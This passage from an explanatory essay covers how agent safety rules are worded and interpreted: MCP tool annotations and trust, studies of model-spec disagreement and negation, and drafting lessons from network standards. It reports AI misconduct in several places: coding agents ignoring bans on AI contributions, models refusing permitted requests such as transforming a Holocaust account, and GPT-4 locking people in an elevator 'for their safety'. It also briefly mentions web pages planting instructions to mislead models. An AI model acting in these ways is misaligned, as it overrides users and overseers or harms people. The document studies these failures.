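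The first discussion and MCP's C# documentation also differ on what `openWorldHint` means. According to the reply in that discussion, the flag isn't well defined, but it marks effects that someone other than the current user can see. Sending a Slack message would count, but changing one's own daily digest would not. The documentation gives web search as an example of an open-world tool. A search has no effect that others can see, so it would be open-world under the documentation and arguably closed-world under the reply.

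OpenAI's *Reference* uses the hint to decide whether to summarize a call's impact before asking for approval. MCP's maintainers care at least as much about what a call returns, because a web page may contain instructions planted to mislead the model. A developer who sets `openWorldHint: false` on a search tool to suit OpenAI's use removes the warning about untrusted content that MCP's use depends on. Requiring an explicit value can't prevent this, since developers following either use would supply one.

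### Why the maintainers call them hints

The maintainers answer most of these problems by saying that clients were never meant to rely heavily on annotations. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to make every annotation a hint, which clients MUST treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Each client decides how much to rely on these hints.

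The maintainers add that annotations "aren't enforcement". A server can be marked read-only and still delete files. Guaranteeing that a tool can't send data out requires network controls or a sandbox. A tool's annotations also can't describe the risk of combining it with other tools. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone, but not in a session where another tool reads web pages and a third can send messages.

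The divergences support limited conclusions, because a dropped or misread hint removes a protection only in a host that relied on it, and the specification advises against relying on the hint alone. Dishonest servers are also a poor objection to the annotations, because the rule on trust already covers them.

But most of these examples involve developers who weren't trying to deceive anyone, including those who built the QGIS server, those who left their tools unlabeled and those whose false values vanished. Calling their labels "untrusted" doesn't determine what a host will do. Two hosts could both treat a server's labels as untrusted and still act differently. One could treat the server's tools as unlabeled, which by the defaults means possibly destructive. The other could do whatever it does for all tools, which in 32 of the 41 hosts means running the call.

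The two values of a hint don't need the same trust either. If a host relies on a false `readOnlyHint: true`, it may skip a prompt it should have shown. If it relies on a false `destructiveHint: true`, the user sees one unnecessary prompt. A host could therefore act on every warning from an untrusted server and ignore every reassurance. Codex CLI partly works this way, since it follows a destructive label even when the tool is also labeled read-only. The specification could recommend this approach without solving the problem of trust, though a server that marked everything as destructive would still tire users with prompts.

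It is also unclear which servers count as trusted. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server that has been installed. These clients therefore treat a company's internal server the same as one downloaded from a stranger, and they rarely apply the rule on untrusted servers.

### The state of the specification in December 2026

The current version of MCP is dated July 28, 2026, and its changelog lists no change to tool annotations. Delimarsky and Soria Parra plan to release the next version on March 30, 2027 (*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026). The official SDKs did not enforce every requirement of an earlier version. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 13 omissions in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, although both passed MCP's conformance tests.

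Several proposals would add annotations. The March 2026 post lists five, including `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. Judging by their names, a value of true would call for more caution in the first two and less in the third, so they would continue the mixed polarity. The most developed proposal, from employees of GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and sensitive data. It grew out of gaps the two companies found when running MCP in their products.

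An interest group with members from companies including GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare now discusses such proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four drafts for discussion, only two of which were among the five in the March post. Under the charter, the group can recommend changes but not make them. The charter's open questions include whether annotations can change between calls, whether a tool's replies should also carry them, and how they should interact with human approval. The maintainers have also suggested questions for judging each new annotation, starting with what a client would do differently because of it.

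*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) lists five priority areas. None is named after annotations, although "improved primitives" might include them. Under the new schedule, a proposal has to be final about two and a half months before a release. If that applies to the March version, any new annotation has to be final by mid-January 2027. If it isn't, the four hints and their defaults will stay unchanged until at least September.

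## Do language models read a safety rule the same way?

Language models often interpret a rule differently, even when judging the same response to the same request. Unclear wording causes some of this disagreement, but it is hard to establish how much. When two JSON parsers read different meals from the same order, a programmer can find the lines of code responsible. A language model has no such lines, so after writing down how it should behave and training it toward that text, its developer has to test what it does.

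### Between the text and the behavior

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation", which makes it sound like an RFC. But its main readers are people, and OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully follow it:

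- Training may lag behind the text, which usually describes behavior up to three months ahead.
- Training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the text.
- Training can't cover every situation.
- A model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

All four can happen even if every sentence in the document is clear. Ambiguity is a separate problem, and OpenAI lists it as one reason for revising the text, because different reasonable interpretations sometimes lead to different behavior.

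### Requests that set two values against each other

The largest study of such disagreements is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025). They took 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that earlier research had found in real conversations with Claude, and drew 150,000 random pairs from them. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each handled about a third of the pairs, writing for each pair a user request that forces a trade-off between the two values.

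In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. This sets "task adherence" against "business optimization". The team also generated versions in which the user already leans toward one of the values, which tripled the number of requests. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests and identified a more varied subset of 300,000.

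Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Zhang and colleagues scored their disagreement in three steps:

1. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it).
2. An automated classifier placed each model's answer on both scales.
3. The team computed the standard deviation of the models' scores, a measure of spread, for each value and kept the larger one.

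Suppose five models score 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 on the first value and all score 3 on the second. The standard deviations are about 2 and 0, so the disagreement score is about 2. The team counted a score of 1.5 or more as high, which means at least two models are three or more points apart. Of the 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it across most of the models.

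### From disagreement to violations

Zhang and colleagues then checked the five OpenAI models against the April 2025 Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole spec, the request and the response, and chose "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". A response failed if most judges chose either "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios.

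| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| at least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| all five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers, a clear rule should normally let at least one pass, so it is more surprising for all five to fail than for one to. The study calls failure by all five "frequent non-compliance". It was 4.6 times as common in the last column as in random scenarios. When the team sorted scenarios by disagreement score, the rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest range to 9.7% in the highest, a factor of more than 13. The study's summary therefore gives a range of 5 to 13 times. Even in the highest range, at least one model passed in about 90% of scenarios.

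The judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 responses, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Failing a response whenever at least one judge objects raises the 9.7% to 49.4%, about five times as high.

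### Principles that conflict

The Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricted dangerous content. Zhang and colleagues found requests for information that could be risky in general but also had legitimate uses in research, and the list of restricted content didn't mention the risk. A model could violate the safety rules by helping, or the rule about good intentions by refusing.

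In another case, the judges read the same passages differently. A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal compliant because the Model Spec lets an assistant push back, like a conscientious employee, when a request is against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it noncompliant because the Model Spec allows a model to transform user-supplied text, even on sensitive subjects.

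Models can also behave differently without any of them failing. When a user asked how to build self-defense tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some then suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others offered no alternative, and the judges passed them all. This is a fork because the text permits both responses, even though suggesting legal options is clearly more useful to a frightened person.

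### Text, training or judges?

A high failure rate in disputed scenarios could come from the text, the models' training or the judges. One judge's quirks probably did not create the correlation, because the study used three judges from different companies and measured disagreement with a separate procedure built around Claude 4 Opus. But o3 judged its own responses along with the others. The researchers checked examples by hand and concluded that most disputes between judges came from different interpretations of the text, though they gave no count.

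Other evidence suggests that a judge needs more than the model specification alone. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which has 596 prompts for 225 clauses. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, gets the whole Model Spec and a short note on what compliance means for each prompt. Guo and Wolfe write that the document should be sufficient in theory, but that the notes make grading more accurate in practice. The judges in the 2025 study had no such notes. OpenAI's models scored between 72% and 89% on this test, which uses simple, everyday requests.

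Inconsistency remains even when a developer's own model is the judge. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested 16 models from six developers this way and found gaps of up to 20% in the consistency between specification, model and judge.

Zhang and colleagues' design can't separate the effects of the text from those of training. OpenAI publishes one Model Spec for all five models, so the current text alone can't explain why two of them answer differently, and their size or training must differ too. The text may have left room for both answers, or it may have been clear and one model learned it less well. Scenarios in which all five fail are better evidence that the text is at fault, but OpenAI might have added a clear rule that it had not yet trained any of them to follow. Some requests may also be difficult enough to produce both varied and bad answers.

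Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. OpenAI revises its models and its Model Spec on separate schedules, and outsiders don't know which version shaped which model. They add that models show no disagreement if they all happen to resolve a conflict the same way. The 2025 study contains a likely example. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they were supposed to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The disagreement score was low, but the judges found that every response violated the Model Spec.

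*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models that perform the same task, concludes that disagreement between models is strong evidence that something needs a closer look, while agreement is weak evidence of correctness because the models share training data and defaults. It therefore seems right to use the disagreement scores to show a drafter where to look, though somebody still has to read the text.

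### Five conflicts in the text itself

Xie and colleagues ignored the models' behavior and searched the August 2026 Model Spec for rules that conflict, with a language model as the search tool. A conflict counted only if there was a realistic situation in which both rules applied, no response could satisfy both, and nothing else in the document settled the matter. Both rules also had to have the same authority level, because the Model Spec already makes higher-level rules override lower ones. The tool reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five. Three of them are:

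- **Broken code.** A user submits code that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code in return. One rule tells the model not to change anything the user didn't ask it to change. Another expects code meant for use to run without syntax errors.
- **A false sentence.** A developer's program requests a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and will process the output automatically. One rule forbids comments in such output, and another tells the model to point out false premises.
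- **A secret omission.** A local law requires the model to leave something out and also forbids it to acknowledge the omission. One rule requires compliance with the law, and another requires the model to disclose anything it omits for legal reasons.

These resemble the contradiction in RFC 6487, where each sentence is reasonable on its own. One of the other two conflicts is less convincing. In it, a parent describes putting a child at risk and asks for reassurance. Under one rule, the model "may" be polite to avoid making certain concerns worse, and another rule forbids flattery. A model that declines to flatter the parent violates neither rule, because "may" only gives permission.

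OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions. The study shows that the text contains real conflicts, but it didn't test whether those conflicts make models behave differently. The 2025 study measured differences in behavior but could not reliably trace them to the text.

Xie and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about model judges. When they gave a model the whole document in one prompt and asked for conflicts, it reported 16, but review confirmed none of them. The model often missed a nearby exception that resolved the conflict. The judges in the 2025 study also read the whole document at once, so some of the violations they reported may be similar mistakes.

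### Reading rules as statutes

Researchers can isolate the effect of a rule's text by having several models apply it to the same response. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) did this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. Five open-weight models from three companies judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models split in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one of which requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they split in more than 85%.

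To handle vague rules, He and colleagues borrow two remedies from the courts. The first is to tell the judge, here a language model, how to interpret a rule. They wrote 12 reading strategies based on legal practice, including a narrow one that keeps to the literal text and a broad one that considers the rule's purpose. Without instructions, all five models leaned toward the broad reading overall, though to different degrees and not for every rule. The team then gave all five models the same strategy and tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement among the models usually fell, but for some rules only a few of the strategies helped.

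The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. For this test, one model judged each response 12 times, once with each strategy. He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 if all 12 verdicts agree and 1 if they split evenly. A split of 11 to 1 gives about 0.41. Another model proposed new wordings, and the team selected those that lowered the entropy without, in the opinion of most of seven human reviewers, substantially changing the meaning. The rules appear here in shortened form:

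| Original: the response must | Revised: the response must | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
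| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The model and the conversations stayed the same, so the new wording caused the change. This is the best evidence in these studies that a rule's text can produce divergent readings. But part of the improvement probably comes from the revised rule requiring less. Under the original rule, a literal reader might fail a soup recipe because it does not "discourage and oppose" torture, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would pass it. Under the revised rule, both pass it because the recipe doesn't promote torture. The revision also drops the duty to speak out against torture when the subject comes up, a duty the drafters may have wanted. He and colleagues acknowledge that more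 consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended.

### Do models obey "not"?

The first three revisions in the table replace a positive duty with a prohibition. That made the model's verdicts more consistent, but judging whether a text breaks a prohibition is different from obeying one. People often take longer to understand negative sentences, and language models have their own difficulties with them.

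In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions from six existing test sets, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The full set has 105,048 examples. When the eight models they tested had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models were more likely to repeat an answer if they had been confident in it.

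These are odd questions that nobody would normally ask, and a model may treat the "not" as a typing error. A direct prohibition is closer to a safety rule. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. Rana first measured the probability P₀ that the model would produce the word without the prohibition, then fitted this formula to 40,000 answers:

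p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The formula gives a violation rate of about 5% if the model would almost never have used the word, and about 45% if it was certain to use it. The observed rates were similar, at 5% when P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. In 27% of the failures, naming the forbidden word in the prohibition made the model more likely to use it.

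Other tests found far fewer failures. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. They avoided the banned words in 82% to 98% of cases, compared with 25% to 34% without the ban. One of the best results came from a model with only four billion parameters. Taboo is easier than Rana's test because a player can describe a word in many ways, whereas Rana banned the one natural answer. *NegNLI-BR* (2026), a Portuguese test of whether one sentence follows from another, found that many recent models, including some small ones, handle negation well.

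The failures seem concentrated where a prohibition opposes what the model would otherwise do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found the same pattern in programming, where models followed more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual way of writing code and noticeably fewer of those that didn't. The study suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because the second requires a model to suppress a habit. This matters for safety rules because a prohibition is only needed where the model might otherwise do what it forbids.

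*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or with the word "not". A model may therefore interpret "insecure" and "not secure" differently.

Models also differ more from one another on negated sentences. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, had 16 models agree or disagree with proposals about 14 moral dilemmas. Pairs of models gave matching verdicts 73% of the time for "They should do this" and 59% for "They should not do this". Elkins and Chun caution that they did not test obedience to instructions. Forcing models to choose between "agree" and "disagree" also exaggerated how often they endorsed an action.

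A model's training can matter far more than an instruction's wording. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) tested a robot-control model on instructions that exclude something. In simulation, the model succeeded in 2.6% of tasks before additional training on negation and in 88% afterward. The instructions were the same, so a drafter who saw only the first result might have blamed the wording.

### Clear rules that models do not follow

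Many open-source projects have rules about contributions from AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four combinations of a coding agent and a model on such rules. The agents sometimes followed rules that add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI. Other rules bar the agent from contributing at all or require it to leave a certain step to a person, and no agent followed these without help.

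One reason is that the agents rarely read the rules, opening the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But even when the researchers quoted the ban on AI contributions word for word, three of the four agents never refused. The fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, refused at most 10% of the time, which may be noise. The rule about leaving a step to a person had no effect in any condition, though that result is based on only nine or ten valid runs per agent. An agent that obeys a ban must abandon its assigned task, so these failures may come more from choosing between two instructions than from misreading either.

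Wording still has some influence on whether agents follow a rule. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) studied the file where developers write instructions for coding agents, and found that agents followed conditional rules less often than rules that gave a direct instruction or an explanation.

The effect of new wording can also depend on the software around the model. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) compared two versions of a specification for dividing revenue. GPT-5.6-Sol's results differed between the versions by 1.2 percentage points in Claude Code and 12.9 in Codex, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's differed by 6.3 points in Claude Code and 0.4 in Codex. The paper advises retesting a specification whenever it moves to different agent software.

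A model may not follow its own priorities even when its instructions state them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values and compared the rankings with the models' choices in moral dilemmas. When they repeated the dilemmas with each model's ranking in its instructions, a few models became more consistent with their rankings, but many, including the Claude models, became less consistent.

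## How should an agent safety specification be worded?

Drafters control what a rule requires, though not how well a model follows it. Most published advice on drafting comes from people who study network protocols, and it applies to AI agents by analogy. Programmers turn a network standard into code that treats the same message the same way each time. An agent specification may also guide a language model, which interprets the words again with every request. The analogy is closest for the parts that ordinary code acts on, such as MCP's tool annotations.

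In the example below, an AI agent tries to delete a file with a tool called `delete_file`, and the host has to decide whether to ask the user first.

### Stating what happens afterward

Dang and colleagues sorted 145 faults in 5G standards, all accepted by two experts, according to what the text left open. In 95 of them, a program was supposed to accept a message, but the text didn't settle the program's new state, its reply, or what it should clean up. Stating those three things would address nearly two-thirds of the faults. The paper's appendix offers sentence templates for most kinds of fault, which the last column applies to file deletion.

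| What the text leaves open | Faults | Template, shortened | Applied to `delete_file` |
|---|---|---|---|
| the result, because no rule covers it | 24 | after accepting M, update X, send Y, and remove or keep Z | After deleting a file, the tool MUST report its name and keep a copy for 30 days. |
| the result, because the text allows several | 71 | use A; programs may agree on B through field C; without C, use A | The tool MUST move files to the trash unless the host has set `erase`. |
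| whether to act on a message at all | 13 | on receiving M, do A; if condition C is false, do B | The host MUST ask the user; if it can't reach the user, it MUST refuse. |
| the order of events | 17 | finish A before B; if both happen at once, A wins | The host MUST get approval before it calls the tool; if the user cancels at the same moment, the cancellation wins. |
| whether a process ever ends | 5 | if no reply comes within T, retry at most N times, then stop | If the user hasn't answered after ten minutes, the host MUST refuse and inform the agent. |

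In the other 15 faults, more than one rule could apply to the same message, and the advice is to make the rules' conditions mutually exclusive.

These counts are good evidence of what drafters of 5G standards tend to leave out. They don't show that the templates work, because Dang and colleagues didn't rewrite the standards and give them to programmers. A template also can't ensure that the drafter chooses well. For example, keeping a copy of a deleted file for 30 days helps a user who deleted the wrong file but harms one who wanted a confidential file gone.

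The same kinds of omission can occur in agent protocols. A 5G network may tell a base station to release several of a phone's data sessions, one of which no longer exists. One program skips the missing session and releases the others, while another disconnects the phone entirely. Similarly, an agent may ask a tool to delete ten files when one is already gone, and the protocol may not specify whether the tool should still delete the rest.

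### Where to be strict

*The Fault in Our Drafts* recommends that drafters of new RPKI standards examine whether each mandatory check is necessary. Validators should enforce a rule strictly only where security or operation depends on it, and the standards should be stricter for certificate issuers than for validators. This advice comes from the history of RPKI, whose designers adopted the flexible X.509 format and then prohibited most of its flexibility. Developers could therefore reuse less existing code, and they often left out checks that made no difference to the outcome.

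The paper also contains evidence against its advice to be stricter on issuers than on validators. The extension that assigns network numbers had no use in RPKI operations until a newer kind of authorization began to rely on it, so a check that seemed pointless became important for security. The team also notes that issuers have less reason to tidy up their files if validators accept them anyway. Thomson and Schinazi object to the robustness principle for the same reason, and that principle is nearly the same as the paper's advice.

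By analogy, a protocol could require server authors to label `delete_file` exactly as specified but let hosts ignore a harmless extra field. Ignoring a missing label, however, could leave the user unprotected.

The team also recommends practical aids. It published its test cases, runs a web service that alerts network operators when validators disagree, and built search tools that collect every passage related to a given rule or term. In one trial, a language model found all the definitions of a term for network numbers, which exposed a mismatch between the term's intended contents and its formal type. The team leaves people to decide what counts as a fault.

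### Listing each party's duties

The IETF's new DMARC standard, RFC 9989, gives domain owners and mail receivers "some leeway" over which parts to implement. A separate section therefore defines full participation, with five requirements for owners and seven for receivers. For example, an owner must publish a policy and set up a mailbox for reports, and a receiver must look for the policy and work out whether each message passes. All but one of the 12 requirements use MUST or MUST NOT.

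A list like this makes it easy to check a claim of full support, but only for the requirements it includes. The receivers' list omits the testing flag `t`, so a receiver could meet all seven requirements and still ignore an owner's request for a test. A summary can also contradict the rest of the specification, as happened with the rule on `p=reject`.

MCP defines its labels carefully but requires little of hosts, so it might benefit from a similar list. The list might require any host that claims full support to ask the user before running a tool without a label. Developers of autonomous agents would probably decline to make that claim, but users would at least know which hosts ask. The IETF published the DMARC list only in May 2026, too recently to tell whether it has made receivers more consistent.

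### Five questions about a new label

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have published the only advice here that is specifically about safety labels for agents. They suggest five questions to ask about any proposed annotation:

1. What client behavior does it enable? If no client would do anything differently, the annotation probably doesn't belong in the protocol.
2. Does it need trust to be useful? A display title is useful even from an untrusted server, but a client can act on a read-only label only if it believes it.
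3. Could `_meta` handle it instead? This existing field holds custom data, which is enough if one organization runs both the server and the client.
4. Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools, which can be dangerous even if each tool seems harmless alone?
5. Is it a hint or a contract? A hint informs a decision and remains useful when some servers get it wrong. If the annotation is valuable only when it is true, its author is asking for a contract, which belongs in access controls or the software that runs the tool.

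Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, raised the first question when he couldn't see how a client would use the annotations in an early draft of one proposal. Clients could, in principle, use all four existing hints. For instance, `destructiveHint: true` lets a client show a warning before `delete_file` runs. Yet only one of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined used that hint to decide whether to ask for confirmation.

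The third question partly addresses this, because the maintainers advise authors to try a label in `_meta` and return with evidence of its use. Such a trial has limited reach, since ordinary clients ignore unknown keys.

A client that skips the approval prompt because of `readOnlyHint` protects the user only if the label is accurate. By the maintainers' test in the fifth question, this use arguably needs a contract rather than a hint.

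The maintainers describe the questions as tentative and expect them to change. The questions draw on experience with earlier proposals, but nobody has tested whether they lead to better annotations.

### Requiring authors to discuss security

Another approach is to tell drafters what to discuss and leave the wording to them. In October 1993 a one-sentence rule made a security section compulsory in every RFC. A 43-page set of guidelines followed in July 2003, naming the attacks that authors had to consider. Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, measured the text of 8,437 RFCs to see what changed:

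| Average for RFCs published | before the rule | between the rule and the guidelines | after the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| share with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| words in that section, if present | 39 | 170 | 324 |
| share of ten security topics mentioned | 0.9% | 6.8% | 13.0% |

The sections had started from almost nothing. The first one, in 1990, stated only that the memo didn't discuss security.

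The rule probably didn't cause all of the change. The share of RFCs with a security section rose from zero to over 90% in the year before the rule appeared, either because authors already agreed on the practice or because they knew the rule was coming. The sections became longer and covered a wider range of topics only after it appeared. But the study has no comparison group, and interest in Internet security might have grown over those decades without any rule.

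More discussion doesn't necessarily mean fewer divergences. Whitaker and colleagues didn't measure whether products became more secure, and doubt that anyone could do so satisfactorily. One of their cases, RFC 8342, describes how network devices store their configuration. It doesn't specify who should clear out expired entries, and other researchers found that this made a denial-of-service attack possible. Its 115-word security section is of typical length and wrongly states that the design has no effect on security. Cleanup is one of the three things that Dang and colleagues want drafters to state, and a template with a question about it might have exposed the omission. A longer security section would have helped only if the drafters had already noticed the omission.

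Lewis (2021), in *Investigating Potential Security Vulnerability Manifestation through Various Analyses & Inferences*, calls security requirements arguably inconsistent across almost 8,900 RFCs. Whitaker and colleagues recommend that other standards bodies also require a security section. Such a requirement would probably get authors to write about the risks of deletion in an agent protocol, but the protocol would still need a rule for what a host does when `delete_file` has no label.

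### Three design choices for one deletion

Suppose the drafters of an agent protocol want servers to label `delete_file` so that hosts can determine when to ask for confirmation. They have to choose between a true-or-false flag and a list of named values, between a default and a required value, and between rejecting and ignoring values a host doesn't recognize. In the last two rows, a newer server uses the value `shred`, which the host doesn't recognize.

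| Option | What happens with `delete_file` | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| true-or-false flag | the label is `destructive: true`, and the host asks | the user sees the same prompt whether the file goes to the trash or disappears for good |
| list of named values | the label is `trash` or `erase`, and the host asks only about `erase` | drafters have to define every value, and older hosts won't know later additions |
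| cautious default | the host treats a missing label as destructive and asks | users also get prompts for unlabeled tools that only read files |
| required value | the host refuses to load the tool without a label | existing tools stop working until their authors add labels |
| reject unknown values | the host refuses to run the tool | the user can't delete files with it until the host has an update |
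| ignore unknown values | the host treats `shred` as a missing label and, with a cautious default, asks | if a new value demands more than a prompt, the extra protection is lost |

Named values can prevent contradictions. In MCP, `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` can each be true, false or missing. That allows nine combinations, including one that labels a tool both read-only and destructive. A single field with the values `read`, `add` and `destroy` allows only four cases, including a missing value, and none is contradictory.

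This works only for alternatives that exclude each other, so separate questions still need separate fields. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) makes a similar point about labels for harmful conversations. It uses one label for whether a user asked for something harmful and another for whether harmful text appeared, because a single label can't distinguish the two. Extra values are also useless if receivers can't apply them. DMARC's percentage tag allowed 101 values, but receivers handled only two of them reliably.

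A specification that requires a value still needs a default, because a host that connects directly to a stranger's server may receive a tool without a label. Refusing every unlabeled tool would be drastic, since more than half of the tools in Afsar's sample had no annotations.

The effect of ignoring an unknown value also depends on the default. If a missing label meant "harmless", a host that ignored `shred` would delete the file without asking. Even a cautious default isn't always enough. If a later version adds a value meaning that two people must approve, an older host that ignores it will ask only one, unless the protocol has had a must-understand marker from the start. RFC 9989 instead constrains new tags, which should not change what existing records mean to older receivers.

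The evidence for these problems comes mainly from failures in other protocols. None of the studies above compared how programmers implemented two versions of an agent protocol.

### How much detail helps?

Berlin and Swanda compared short and long versions of a rule for sorting conversations into harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. The short version was a paragraph. The long version, which they call a constitution, added decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples, and ran to more than 300 lines for harassment.

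Six models labeled 1,200 real conversations for each category, using both the paragraph and the long version. With the paragraph, a pair of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the models and the category. With the long version, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as one for fiction with no real target.

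The equivalent agent specification would replace "do not delete important files" with rulings on temporary files, duplicates and files the agent created. This is again an analogy, because labeling a conversation differs from deciding whether to act.

The extra length makes the rule harder for people to use. In a separate test with the long version, three human annotators failed to agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations about nonviolent crime, compared with 84 for three models. Berlin and Swanda think people can't keep so many rulings in mind and fall back on intuition. The smallest OpenAI model they tested also had about ten times as much disagreement as the larger ones. A long rule on file deletion might therefore work well for a strong model but badly for a human reviewer.

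He and colleagues express this trade-off as a formula. The drafter looks for the set of rules C that makes the following sum as small as possible:

max D(s) + λ · Ω

D(s) is the disagreement among reasonable readers about situation s, and "max" means that only the situation with the most disagreement counts. Ω is a penalty for undesirable features of the rules, such as length or poor readability, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. A 300-line rule lowers the disagreement but raises the penalty. In their experiments, He and colleagues used the average disagreement instead of the maximum and revised one rule at a time. Low disagreement isn't enough to make a rule good, though, since "Never delete anything" would score very well.

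### The case for latitude

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic argues for leaving the model room to use judgment, which can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are predictable and make a model easier to evaluate, but says they "fail to anticipate every situation" and can produce poor results when followed rigidly.

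A strict rule such as "Never delete a file without approval" protects a user's documents, but an agent that fills the disk with its own temporary files overnight would have to stop until morning. "Delete only what the user would want gone" would let the agent clear those files, but one agent might then delete an old draft of a report that another would keep.

Training experiments give some support to both sides. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained models on either a detailed set of principles or a single one, which was roughly to do what is good for humanity. The single principle worked surprisingly well, producing a model that detected harm better than one trained on human ratings. Detailed principles, however, gave more control over the behaviors they named. A drafter who cares about one behavior, such as deletion, should therefore probably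 write a specific rule for it. The best level of detail may also depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which abstraction and specificity had opposite effects on models before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that shapes a model's behavior.

Standards bodies often leave text open to allow for innovation. According to He and colleagues, legislators use broad language to prepare for circumstances they can't foresee, and sometimes because a bill with several possible meanings is easier to pass.

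But legal institutions limit the damage vague laws can do. Appeal courts correct unusual readings, precedents bind later judges, records of debate show what the drafters meant, and a court can strike down a law too vague to guide anyone. He and colleagues find no comparable safeguards when developers train models on written principles, and conclude that vagueness is riskier there. In one of their examples, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety. It let them out only after being told that some time had passed.

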